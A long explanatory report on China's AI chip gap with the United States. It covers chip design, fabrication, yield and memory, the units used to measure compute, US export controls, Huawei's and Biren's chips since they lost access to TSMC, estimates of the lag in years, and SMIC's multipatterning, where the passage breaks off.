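# China's AI Chip Gap with the United States: Chip Design, Manufacturing, Patents and Self-Reliance

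## AI chips, how they are made, and how a gap between them is measured

China's AI chip gap is how far Chinese companies trail American ones in supplying the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The best Chinese chip does less work per second than the best American one, and Chinese companies make fewer chips. Huawei, a telecommunications company and China's leading designer of AI chips, trails the American market leader, Nvidia, on both measures, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share includes the chips that China makes itself.

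The Chinese government has treated semiconductors as a top industrial priority for more than a decade. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Analysts disagree about how far behind Chinese firms are, and about whether the restrictions slow those firms down or help them catch up by protecting their home market. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but much of it arises because analysts measure different things. One may compare finished chips and another may compare factories, yet both report the gap in years.

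### From design file to finished package

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Huawei's line is called Ascend. "Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package, which holds several dies and their memory.

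Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuits and check that they will work, and they can license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout.

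The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC in Taiwan does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The foundry then washes away part of the coating and etches the pattern into the material below. Shorter wavelengths of light produce finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese foundries therefore draw their finest lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, which is slower and costs more.

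A foundry names each generation of its manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The figure once described a real dimension on the chip but is now closer to a model number, and two foundries' "5 nm" processes can differ considerably. A better measure is transistor density, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) in each square millimetre of silicon. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's N3P process, which is used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips, reaches roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), while the best process that the Chinese foundry SMIC has in mass production reaches 113. A lithography machine can print a single die of at most about 850 mm², so the largest TSMC die has room for about 190 billion transistors and the largest SMIC die for about 96 billion. Real chips hold fewer because no design packs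 every part at the maximum density, but the two-to-one ratio is a fair first estimate of how much the older process limits a designer.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A stray particle or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain such a defect, so yield falls as dies grow. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 88 dies of 800 mm², and in practice fewer because some space is wasted at the round edge. If 60 fit, the foundry gets 48 good dies at a yield of 80 per cent, but only 24 at 40 per cent for the same money and machine time. A foundry with poor yield can therefore make a respectable chip but be unable to produce it in large numbers.

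The logic die, which does the arithmetic, gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies that the packaging firm places beside it. Both sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with thousands of short copper connections that carry far more data than the wires on a circuit board could. TSMC calls its version of this assembly CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Packaging also lets designers build chips larger than a single die, which can be at most about 850 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. The foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping.

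Memory and packaging were secondary to the logic chip for most of the history of computing, but they now matter much more. HBM rose from about half of the component cost of leading American AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also calculates that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. A designer short of logic dies could therefore outbid other buyers, such as phone makers, but there were few other buyers to outbid for HBM.

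China has a company at every one of these steps.

| Step | United States and allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | Empyrean |
| Lithography machines | ASML | SMEE |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

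The gap between the two columns is large, but it varies by row. China is weakest in lithography. SMEE, the Shanghai company that leads the Chinese effort, announced a machine for 28 nm chips in December 2023, while TSMC was already manufacturing at 28 nm by 2011. Both dates come from *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, an August 2024 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Empyrean at that time conceded in a prospectus that its software could not yet handle a full digital design alone. China appears stronger in packaging. Chinese firms have done conventional assembly for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging as a Chinese strength, though experts at a 2024 ITIF roundtable thought that China still lacked the most advanced packaging, which AI chips need.

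### Arithmetic and memory

What an AI chip can do depends mostly on how many operations it performs per second and on its memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second it can move between its memory and its logic die. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and has become the industry's standard for comparison, has 80 GB of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s).

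The number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on how many bits represent each number. AI chips mainly use the FP16, FP8 and FP4 formats, which have 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but models still work surprisingly well with them, and the circuits that multiply them take up less silicon. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOPS) in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. A model also takes up half as much memory in FP8 as in FP16.

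Whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth matters more depends on the job. When someone sends a question to a language model, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decode. A model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, fills 70 GB of an H100's memory when stored in FP8. To write one token, the chip must read all 70 GB, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. The arithmetic for that token is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which take the chip only 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time during decode. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed at which the chip writes the answer, while faster arithmetic would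 barely change it.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip still reads the parameters once, in 21 milliseconds, but it uses each of them 2,000 times, and that arithmetic takes about 140 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Training is similar because it also processes long stretches of text at once, but training a large model adds a third limit, the speed of the links between thousands of chips.

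The decode figures assume the extreme case of a single user. Companies that serve models process many users' requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, which moves decode closer to the arithmetic limit. Decode still falls short of that limit because the chip also stores a running record of each conversation (the KV cache) and must reread every user's record for every token. A chip with weak arithmetic and good bandwidth can therefore be decent at decode but poor at prefill. Huawei now sells its current chip in two versions, one for prefill and one for decode.

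### Counting computing power

The output of a company or a country follows from one identity:

total compute = number of chips × performance per chip

The per-chip gap therefore differs from the output gap, and shortfalls in chip performance and chip volume multiply. A company whose chips are half as powerful as its rival's, and which makes a quarter as many, produces an eighth of the computing power. It could in principle make up for weaker chips by making more of them, but the two shortfalls often share a cause, since a foundry without EUV machines gets both less performance from each die and fewer good dies from each wafer.

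To add up chips of different kinds one needs a common unit. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the US Commerce Department's export control office defines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so the first two terms together are simply the TFLOPS figure that a chipmaker advertises. For the H100 this gives

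in FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

in FP16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

or about 15,800 either way. The two agree because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, which is the usual pattern. Where the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Advertised chip speeds can be misleading. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 TFLOPS for the H100 in FP8, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that appear in a regular pattern in a table of numbers. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high (Nvidia, 2024). The export rules use this lower, "dense" figure. Comparing one maker's sparse figure with another's dense figure introduces a twofold error, and comparing one chip in FP4 with another in FP8 can do the same.

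Outside legal texts, the more common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Some older chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, have no circuits for FP8, so Epoch AI compares their FP16 figures with the H100's instead. This gives Huawei a higher score than the 8-bit comparison would. For example, a chip that runs at 500 TFLOPS in both FP16 and 8-bit counts as about half an H100 when FP16 figures are compared, but only about a quarter when 8-bit figures are.

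TPP and H100e are theoretical ratings. Neither accounts for memory, so both miss the waiting in the decode example above. They also leave out software and the links between chips. Epoch AI calls H100e, its own unit, an imperfect proxy. The rating probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to be lower than the rating suggests, because Huawei's software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does.

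### What "years behind" can mean

A ratio such as "half an H100" is exact but hard to picture, so people convert it into time. The 2024 ITIF report places China about five years behind in the volume manufacture of leading-edge logic chips and 18 to 24 months behind in the design of a Huawei phone. It also cites Intel's chief executive, who puts the industry as a whole ten years behind, and an investment director, who gives a decade for HBM alone. Some of these estimates may be wrong, but they contradict each other less than they seem to because they measure the lag in different things.

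The simplest way to measure the gap is to take a company's best chip and find how long ago a rival shipped one as good. Epoch AI compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's this way. A second way is to compare manufacturing processes instead of chips, by finding how long ago the rival's foundry first used an equal process. A third is to try to isolate the designers' skill by measuring how well they use the transistors they get. This is the hardest to measure, because a fair test would require both firms to design for the same process.

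An invented case shows how far the answers can part. The leader, A, and the follower, B, have shipped these chips:

| Chip | Year | Density (MTr/mm²) | Logic area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Performance (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2021 | 100 | 800 | 80 | 600 |
| A2 | 2024 | 200 | 800 | 160 | 1,600 |
| B1 | 2026 | 100 | 1,600 | 160 | 1,600 |

B's new chip performs exactly as well as the one that A shipped in 2024, so B is two years behind. But B's foundry uses a process that A's foundry had in 2021, so B is five years behind. Both statements are true. B closed the distance by putting two dies in a package where A needed one, and pays for it with twice the silicon and very likely a larger electricity bill. As for design, B gets 10 TFLOPS from each billion transistors, as A did in 2024, whereas A managed only 7.5 in 2021. B's designers are thus about two years behind, and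 the five-year lag belongs to the factory. (Performance per transistor is a rough test of design, because a firm can raise it simply by running the chip faster and hotter.)

A lag in years also doesn't show how large the performance gap is. If the leader's best chip improves by 60 per cent a year, it is about 6.6 times as powerful as the best chip of a follower four years behind (1.6 to the fourth power). If the leader speeds up to doubling performance every year, the same lag eventually means a factor of 16. The performance gap can therefore grow even if the follower stays four years behind. A four-year lag means that the follower's best chip matches the leader's best from four years ago, not that the follower will catch up in four years, since the leader keeps improving.

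### The instruments of export control

The US government has several legal tools for trying to widen these gaps. The basic one is the licence requirement. An exporter who wants to send a controlled item to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse. Officials may review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they expect to refuse, or case by case, which means they weigh each sale. By changing the review policy, BIS can allow a trade or nearly stop it without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some Nvidia chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

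Performance thresholds determine which chips need a licence. BIS's 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A second threshold covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without it, a buyer could assemble a powerful machine from many small chips that each stay below 4,800. The H100 exceeds this threshold too, since its performance density would be above 18 even if its die were as large as a lithography machine can print. Because the thresholds are precise, chipmakers can design chips to stay under them. TPP also leaves out memory, so these thresholds do not cover it. The January 2026 rule sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

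The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence, whatever the goods' performance. The flash-memory maker YMTC was added in December 2022 and within months had laid off a tenth of its staff and cut its equipment orders, according to ITIF. Under end-use controls, an exporter may need a licence for an otherwise ordinary tool if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips or build a supercomputer.

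The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some products made abroad. Without it, the controls would have limited force, since TSMC is in Taiwan and most HBM comes from South Korea. The rule applies if a product's maker used American technology, software or equipment and the product meets certain other criteria. One version covers chips above the performance threshold that are bound for China, and another covers goods for particular companies on the Entity List. TSMC's factories use some American tools, so the US government can forbid TSMC to make a chip for Huawei even though neither company is American and the chip would never enter the United States.

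Companies that commented on the first version of these rules warned BIS that the rules reached so far that foreign manufacturers would stop using American technology in their products. BIS declined to narrow the rules but said it was watching for signs of this.

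## Chinese chip designs and the estimate of a two-year lag

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and Biren, a Shanghai start-up, lost it in October 2023. Both had already designed AI chips for TSMC's 7 nm generation, and roughly the same design teams then had to work with a worse foundry. This makes the two companies a natural experiment. Their TSMC chips are the best evidence of how good Chinese designers are when manufacturing doesn't hold them back, and their later chips give some idea of how much of the lag comes from manufacturing.

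### The Ascend 910 and the BR100

At the launch of the Ascend 910 in August 2019, Huawei (2019) advertised 256 TFLOPS in FP16 at a maximum power of 310 W and called the chip the most powerful AI processor in the world. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100, reached 112 to 125 TFLOPS, according to ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware. On paper, Huawei's chip was twice as fast, but the V100 dated from 2017 and was made on an older TSMC process. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is a fairer comparison because TSMC made both it and the Ascend 910 at 7 nm. The A100 has a peak of 312 TFLOPS. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the technical documents for Huawei's chips and the servers that use them, and found that the fastest version of the Ascend 910 reached 320 TFLOPS.

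These are all theoretical peaks, and CSET judges that the Ascend 910 fell short of the A100 in practice. Each of its cores has a matrix unit, which multiplies the tables of numbers, and a vector unit, which handles the simpler steps in between. CSET suspects that the vector units were too slow and left the matrix units idle.

Biren announced the BR100 in August 2022, three years after the company's founding. The chip has 77 billion transistors on two dies with a combined area of 1,074 mm², more than a lithography machine can print as a single die. Biren's own figures, which Wccftech listed at the launch, are 1,024 TFLOPS in BF16 (a 16-bit format) and 2,048 trillion operations per second in 8-bit integers. The H100, from the same year, reaches 989 and 1,979. Biren compared the BR100 with the older A100 at the Hot Chips conference (AIwire, 2022), but matching the H100 would be more impressive,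 because TSMC made the H100 on a newer process.

Wccftech wrote that the H100 was about 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the BR100. It probably used Nvidia's sparse 8-bit figure of 3,958, which is 1.9 times Biren's 2,048.

Performance per transistor gives a rough idea of the design itself. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Biren's New GPUs Have 77 Billion Transistors*, and the H100 has 80 billion. Dividing the peak 16-bit rates by these numbers gives

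BR100: 1,024 / 77 = 13.3 TFLOPS per billion transistors

H100: 989 / 80 = 12.4

A100: 312 / 54.2 = 5.8

Biren thus got slightly more out of each transistor than Nvidia did in the same year, and more than twice as much as Nvidia had with the same process generation two years earlier. It did so partly by leaving things out. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) describes a chip devoted almost entirely to matrix units. The BR100 has no circuits for the 64-bit numbers that scientific computing needs. Biren advertised 256 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, but Chips and Cheese calculated that the vector units could manage only about 16, fewer than a gaming card of the time. The BR100 also has less memory bandwidth than the H100, 1.6 TB/s against 3.35, so it would generate a large language model's answers at about half the speed, unless its unusually large 256 MB cache made up some of the difference.

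Nobody outside Biren had seen the BR100 run when the company announced it. HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* called the announcement "basically a paper launch". The first measured results came a few weeks later from MLPerf, a set of standard tests to which companies submit results from their own machines. Biren entered the BR104, a 300 W version with about half the BR100's performance, in two of the six tests: image classification and language understanding, which uses a model called BERT. According to *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, by the chip analyst Gwennap, the BR104 beat Nvidia's A100 on both tests, lost to Nvidia's H100, and used less power than either.

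Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* calculated that a BR100 twice as fast as the BR104 would beat the H100 at image classification, though it cautioned that Nvidia had compiled the per-chip table. Two dies are rarely twice as fast as one, and Chips and Cheese thought the link between Biren's dies could become a bottleneck. The tests also suited the chip, because both models are small and neither generates text token by token, so they put little strain on memory bandwidth. Still, this is a strong result for a first product, and it was measured rather than merely claimed. With a good foundry, Chinese designers could roughly match Nvidia's peak arithmetic, but they hadn't matched the whole product.

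### What happened without TSMC

Huawei lost its foundry in two steps. In May 2019, three months before the Ascend 910 launch, the US government put the company on the Entity List. Fierce Electronics' *Huawei launches AI chip Ascend 910 for AI model training* mentions a partial reprieve for existing business. The listing restricted American suppliers, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips until 2020, when the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple, according to PhoneArena's *SMIC, Huawei use DUV to create 6nm Kirin 9100*. Huawei then had to buy Qualcomm Snapdragon chips without 5G for its next flagship phones.

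Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. Huawei had moved production to SMIC's 7 nm-class process. The fastest version reaches 400 TFLOPS in FP16, against 320 for the best Ascend 910. CSET attributed 40 of the extra 80 TFLOPS to a faster clock, 20 to a second vector unit in each core, and 20 to Huawei counting the vector units' operations, which it had previously left out. Counted the same way, the old chip reaches 340 TFLOPS, so the real gain was about 18 per cent. Nvidia's peak rate more than tripled from the A100 to the H100 in the same two years.

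| Year | Chinese chip | Foundry | Peak 16-bit TFLOPS | Nvidia's best chip | Peak 16-bit TFLOPS | Chinese chip as a multiple of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ascend 910 | TSMC | 256 | V100 | 125 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | Ascend 910, fastest version | TSMC | 320 | A100 | 312 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | BR100 | TSMC | 1,024 | H100 | 989 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | Ascend 910B | SMIC | 400 | H100 | 989 | 0.4 |

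The 910B also has fewer working cores, 20 to 25 instead of 30 to 32, although the cores are very similar. CSET suggests that SMIC's yield may have been so low that Huawei had to switch off defective cores on each die, or that Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity. With 32 cores at the same clock speed, the chip would have reached about 512 TFLOPS (400 × 32/25), still only half the H100's throughput. The missing cores therefore explain a small part of the gap with Nvidia. Most of it arose because Nvidia moved to a denser process while Huawei had to spend two years getting an existing design to work at a new foundry.

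Huawei's phone chips, which its HiSilicon arm designs, went through the same change. The Kirin 9000 of 2020 was made on TSMC's 5 nm process. Its successor, the Kirin 9000S, which appeared in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, was made on SMIC's 7 nm-class process. A teardown reported in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* established this. Huawei said very little about the chip when it went on sale, so most of what is known about its speed comes from tests by outsiders, unlike the figures for the AI chips.

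TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, found two clusters of results for the Kirin 9000S, the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, in a public database of processor benchmarks. One was level with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, a chip in phones from early 2021, and the other with the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 of mid-2022. Qualcomm's flagship when the Mate 60 Pro came out was the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2. Scores collected by Huawei Central suggest that the Kirin 9000S had between 59 and 80 per cent of the 8 Gen 2's speed with all cores in use. Graphics performance was worse, and in HotHardware's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro With Kirin 9000S Tested*, the phone fell behind a Galaxy S21 with the Snapdragon 888.

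Perhaps the most telling comparison is with Huawei's own Kirin 9000. Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* reports that one game ran at 52 frames per second and 7.0 W on the 9000S, against 54 frames per second and 5.8 W on the 9000. In a second game, the 9000S had a slightly higher frame rate and used slightly less power. After three years, Huawei's designers had roughly matched their 2020 chip. Doing so on an older manufacturing process took considerable skill, but Qualcomm kept improving its chips during those years.

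Biren's case is less complete. According to ITIF, the company turned to SMIC after the Entity List cut off its access to TSMC. Even without the listing, TSMC would have needed a licence to make the BR100 for a Chinese customer, because by Biren's own figures the chip has a TPP of 16,384, more than three times the threshold that BIS set in the same month as the listing. Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* lists two products in volume production, the BR106 and the BR166, both from the generation that Biren first showed in 2022. The next generation, the BR20X, was due to launch in 2026 with dedicated FP8 and FP4 circuits. Nvidia's H100 has had FP8 circuits since 2022.

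A lack of money doesn't explain the delay. Biren spent 1.48 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, up 79 per cent in a year, and raised $717 million in its Hong Kong share sale in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Its revenue tripled to 1.03 billion yuan in 2025. *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that revenue then grew by 2,000 per cent year over year, from a very low base, as Nvidia and AMD left the Chinese market. The export controls first cut Biren off from its best foundry and then removed its strongest competitors. Biren has also begun to seek performance gains beyond the chip itself. *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based 'supernodes' to match Nvidia* (Cao, 2026) describes its plan to join more than 1,000 processor cards with optical links.

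These comparisons mix the effect of losing TSMC with the effects of other changes. The Entity List restricts Huawei's access to software and components as well as manufacturing. The Kirin 9000S introduced Huawei's own processor and graphics cores at the same time as it changed factories, and either change could have made the chip slower. The later Ascend 910C is also hard to interpret because many of its logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. The 910B offers the clearest comparison because its cores hardly changed, and CSET concludes from it that export controls "almost certainly slowed Huawei's progress".

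### Where the two years come from

ITIF's August 2024 report is the best-known attempt to estimate China's lag in chip design and manufacturing separately. It puts the manufacturing lag at five years. The design estimate comes from the accompanying press release, *China's Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results, New Report Finds*, in which Stephen Ezell, who wrote the report, puts Chinese firms "about two years behind the global leaders" in designing logic chips.

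ITIF wrote case studies of Chinese companies picked at random from a European list of large research spenders, interviewed experts and held a roundtable with them, and collected data on patents and scientific papers. The patent and paper data measure research activity and can't be converted into years of lag (a later section covers the patents). The Biren case study doesn't provide an estimate of the lag either. It largely repeats the company's account, including the claim that the BR100 broke a world record for computing power, and adds the MLPerf result and an award from a Chinese AI conference.

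ITIF attributes its estimate of an 18-to-24-month lag for the Mate 60 Pro to industry analysts. It quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis and Doug O'Laughlin of the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, who discussed the phone's Kirin 9000S chip on a podcast a few weeks after the phone went on sale. In that conversation, published in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), they put the chip "at worst" 18 months behind the leading edge. This became 18 to 24 months for a phone in ITIF's report, and about two years for the design of logic chips in general in the press release. The report is less definite than the press release, and in one passage it gives about five years for "the design and fabrication" of leading-edge logic chips together.

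The phone tests support the original judgment. The chip's performance fell between that of a Qualcomm chip from early 2021 and one from mid-2022, which put it 15 to 31 months behind in August 2023. A lag of 18 to 24 months is therefore a fair estimate for that phone chip in that year.

Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, is more sceptical that the gap is closing. ITIF quotes him as saying that Chinese companies were two generations behind ten years ago and five years ago, and that "now they're still two generations behind". If a generation takes two to three years, that is a lag of four to six years, which is consistent with ITIF's figure for manufacturing. But ITIF wrote that China was "rapidly closing the gap" in many parts of chip production, whereas by Hutcheson's account China has advanced but is still as far behind as it was. The natural experiment fits his view better, since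 Huawei improved its AI chip after 2020 by far less than Nvidia improved its own.

### How far a phone chip can carry the estimate

A phone chip is a small die that runs on a few watts, has no HBM and doesn't have to work in step with thousands of others. An AI chip needs dies several times as large, which lowers yield, and buyers also care about its memory, its links to other chips and its software. Patel and O'Laughlin argued on the podcast that the step from phone chips to AI chips might be easier than policymakers thought. Huawei has since taken that step, so its AI chips can be assessed directly rather than inferred from its phone chips.

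The Ascend 910B's 400 TFLOPS fall between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, so it was about two years behind Nvidia when it appeared, the same lag as for the phone. But Huawei still had nothing much faster on the market when ITIF published in August 2024. Nvidia had passed the 910B's level about two years before then and come close to it four years before, so the lag in finished AI chips was between two and four years and growing. ITIF also cites an anonymous observer who thought Huawei's best AI chip was comparable in most respects to the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. This is hard to reconcile with CSET's figures, which put the 910B at only 40 per cent of the H100's peak rate.

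The two-year estimate also doesn't measure design alone, because the speed of the Kirin 9000S and the Ascend 910B depends on SMIC's process as well as on Huawei's engineers. If the process was about five years behind and the phone chip only about two, the designers had made up much of the difference, and their own lag was probably less than two years. The BR100 supports this, since Biren matched Nvidia, at least in peak arithmetic, in the year that both had access to TSMC. A designer with an older process can win back some speed with a higher clock, more silicon or more specialised circuits, but each of these uses more power, costs more money or reduces flexibility. Two years better describes the lag of Chinese logic chips around 2022 and 2023, after their designers had done what they could with the manufacturing available to them.

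Huawei and Biren are exceptions in the Chinese chip industry. According to ITIF, Chinese design firms had 8 per cent of the world's chip design revenue in 2022, and none ranked among the 25 largest. ITIF puts the Chinese semiconductor industry's spending on research and development at 7.6 per cent of sales, compared with 18.8 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent at Huawei. The number of Chinese design firms keeps growing. CSIS's *Innovation Competition in Chip Design Between the U.S. and China* counts 3,626 in 2024 and predicts that many of them will go bankrupt.

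### Design software

Chinese designers also depend on foreign tools. American firms make 72 per cent of the world's sales of chip design software and licences, according to CSIS. Chinese suppliers had 11.5 per cent of their home market in 2020, up from 6.2 per cent in 2018, and ITIF reported a forecast of only 14 per cent for 2025.

Huawei announced in March 2023 that it had developed design tools for chips of 14 nm and above, probably together with Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier. Empyrean went further, claiming full support for digital chips at 7 nm and for analog chips (which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio) at 5 nm. That claim is hard to reconcile with the gaps in digital design that the company admitted in its prospectus. Observers cited by ITIF expected Chinese progress in the medium term to come mainly at 14 nm and above.

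The Ascend 910B and the Kirin 9000S are 7 nm-class chips, so Huawei's announcement doesn't explain how it designed them. A company can keep using software it already has, at least for a while. Designing for a new process is harder, because the software needs an exact model of what the foundry can print, which the toolmaker and the foundry have to develop together. The US government has put export controls on software for gate-all-around transistors, the successor to the type in today's 7 nm and 5 nm chips. The controls have had little effect on China so far, since SMIC isn't yet making such transistors in volume, but they would matter much more if SMIC caught up.

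### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent assessments suggest that the two-year estimate is out of date, although they examine finished chips and factories rather than design alone. In 2026, SemiAnalysis compared die photographs of Huawei's two latest phone chips, the Kirin 9020 and its successor, the Kirin 9030. The two have almost the same area, but SMIC's denser new process made room on the 9030 for an extra processor core, more graphics and AI cores, and larger caches. Huawei's designers could evidently use more transistors as soon as SMIC could supply them.

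Huawei's new Kirin 9030 still seems to be far behind its rivals. In November 2025, Sohail's *Kirin 9030’s 9-Core CPU Cluster Spotted In Latest Benchmark Leak* reported scores on which competing flagship chips were up to 346 per cent faster. Qualcomm's chips became about 30 per cent faster on one core and 70 per cent faster on all cores in the two years between the Snapdragon 888 and the 8 Gen 2. Leaked scores often come from unfinished phones, and this one probably makes the Kirin look worse than it is. Even half the reported gap would be more than two years of progress at Qualcomm's rate. Sohail doesn't blame Huawei's designers for the gap.

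Huawei has begun to design its AI chips to suit what SMIC can make. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

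## SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process and Huawei's plan to stack logic

Huawei's newest AI chip depends on SMIC, which is China's only 7 nm-class foundry, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Reaching that density with DUV machines costs more with each generation, and Huawei is now looking to add transistors by stacking one die on another.

### Fine lines from coarse light

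The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k depends on the foundry's methods and can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which they reach by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion" lithography). Their limit is

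0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

or a pitch of about 71 nm. In practice, foundries stay near 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine can print lines less than half as far apart in one exposure.

The finest wires in SMIC's current process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, far below what DUV can print directly. SMIC reaches this pitch by printing a coarse pattern and then multiplying the lines without the lithography machine. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out the likely sequence for the fins, the thin upright silicon ridges that carry a transistor's current, in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, SemiAnalysis's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip.

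SMIC first prints temporary lines with a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy with a DUV machine. It covers them with a thin, even film and etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of every line. SMIC then dissolves the original lines, leaving only these side walls. There are twice as many walls as there were lines, so this process, called double patterning, halves the pitch to 64 nm. Quadruple patterning repeats the process with the walls as the temporary lines, which halves the pitch again to 32 nm. A final etch transfers the pattern into the silicon.

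The walls form against the edges of existing lines, so they are automatically in the right place. But the method makes only long, evenly spaced parallel lines, and a circuit needs lines that stop and start. SMIC has to cut the lines with further exposures, each of which needs its own mask and must line up with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres.

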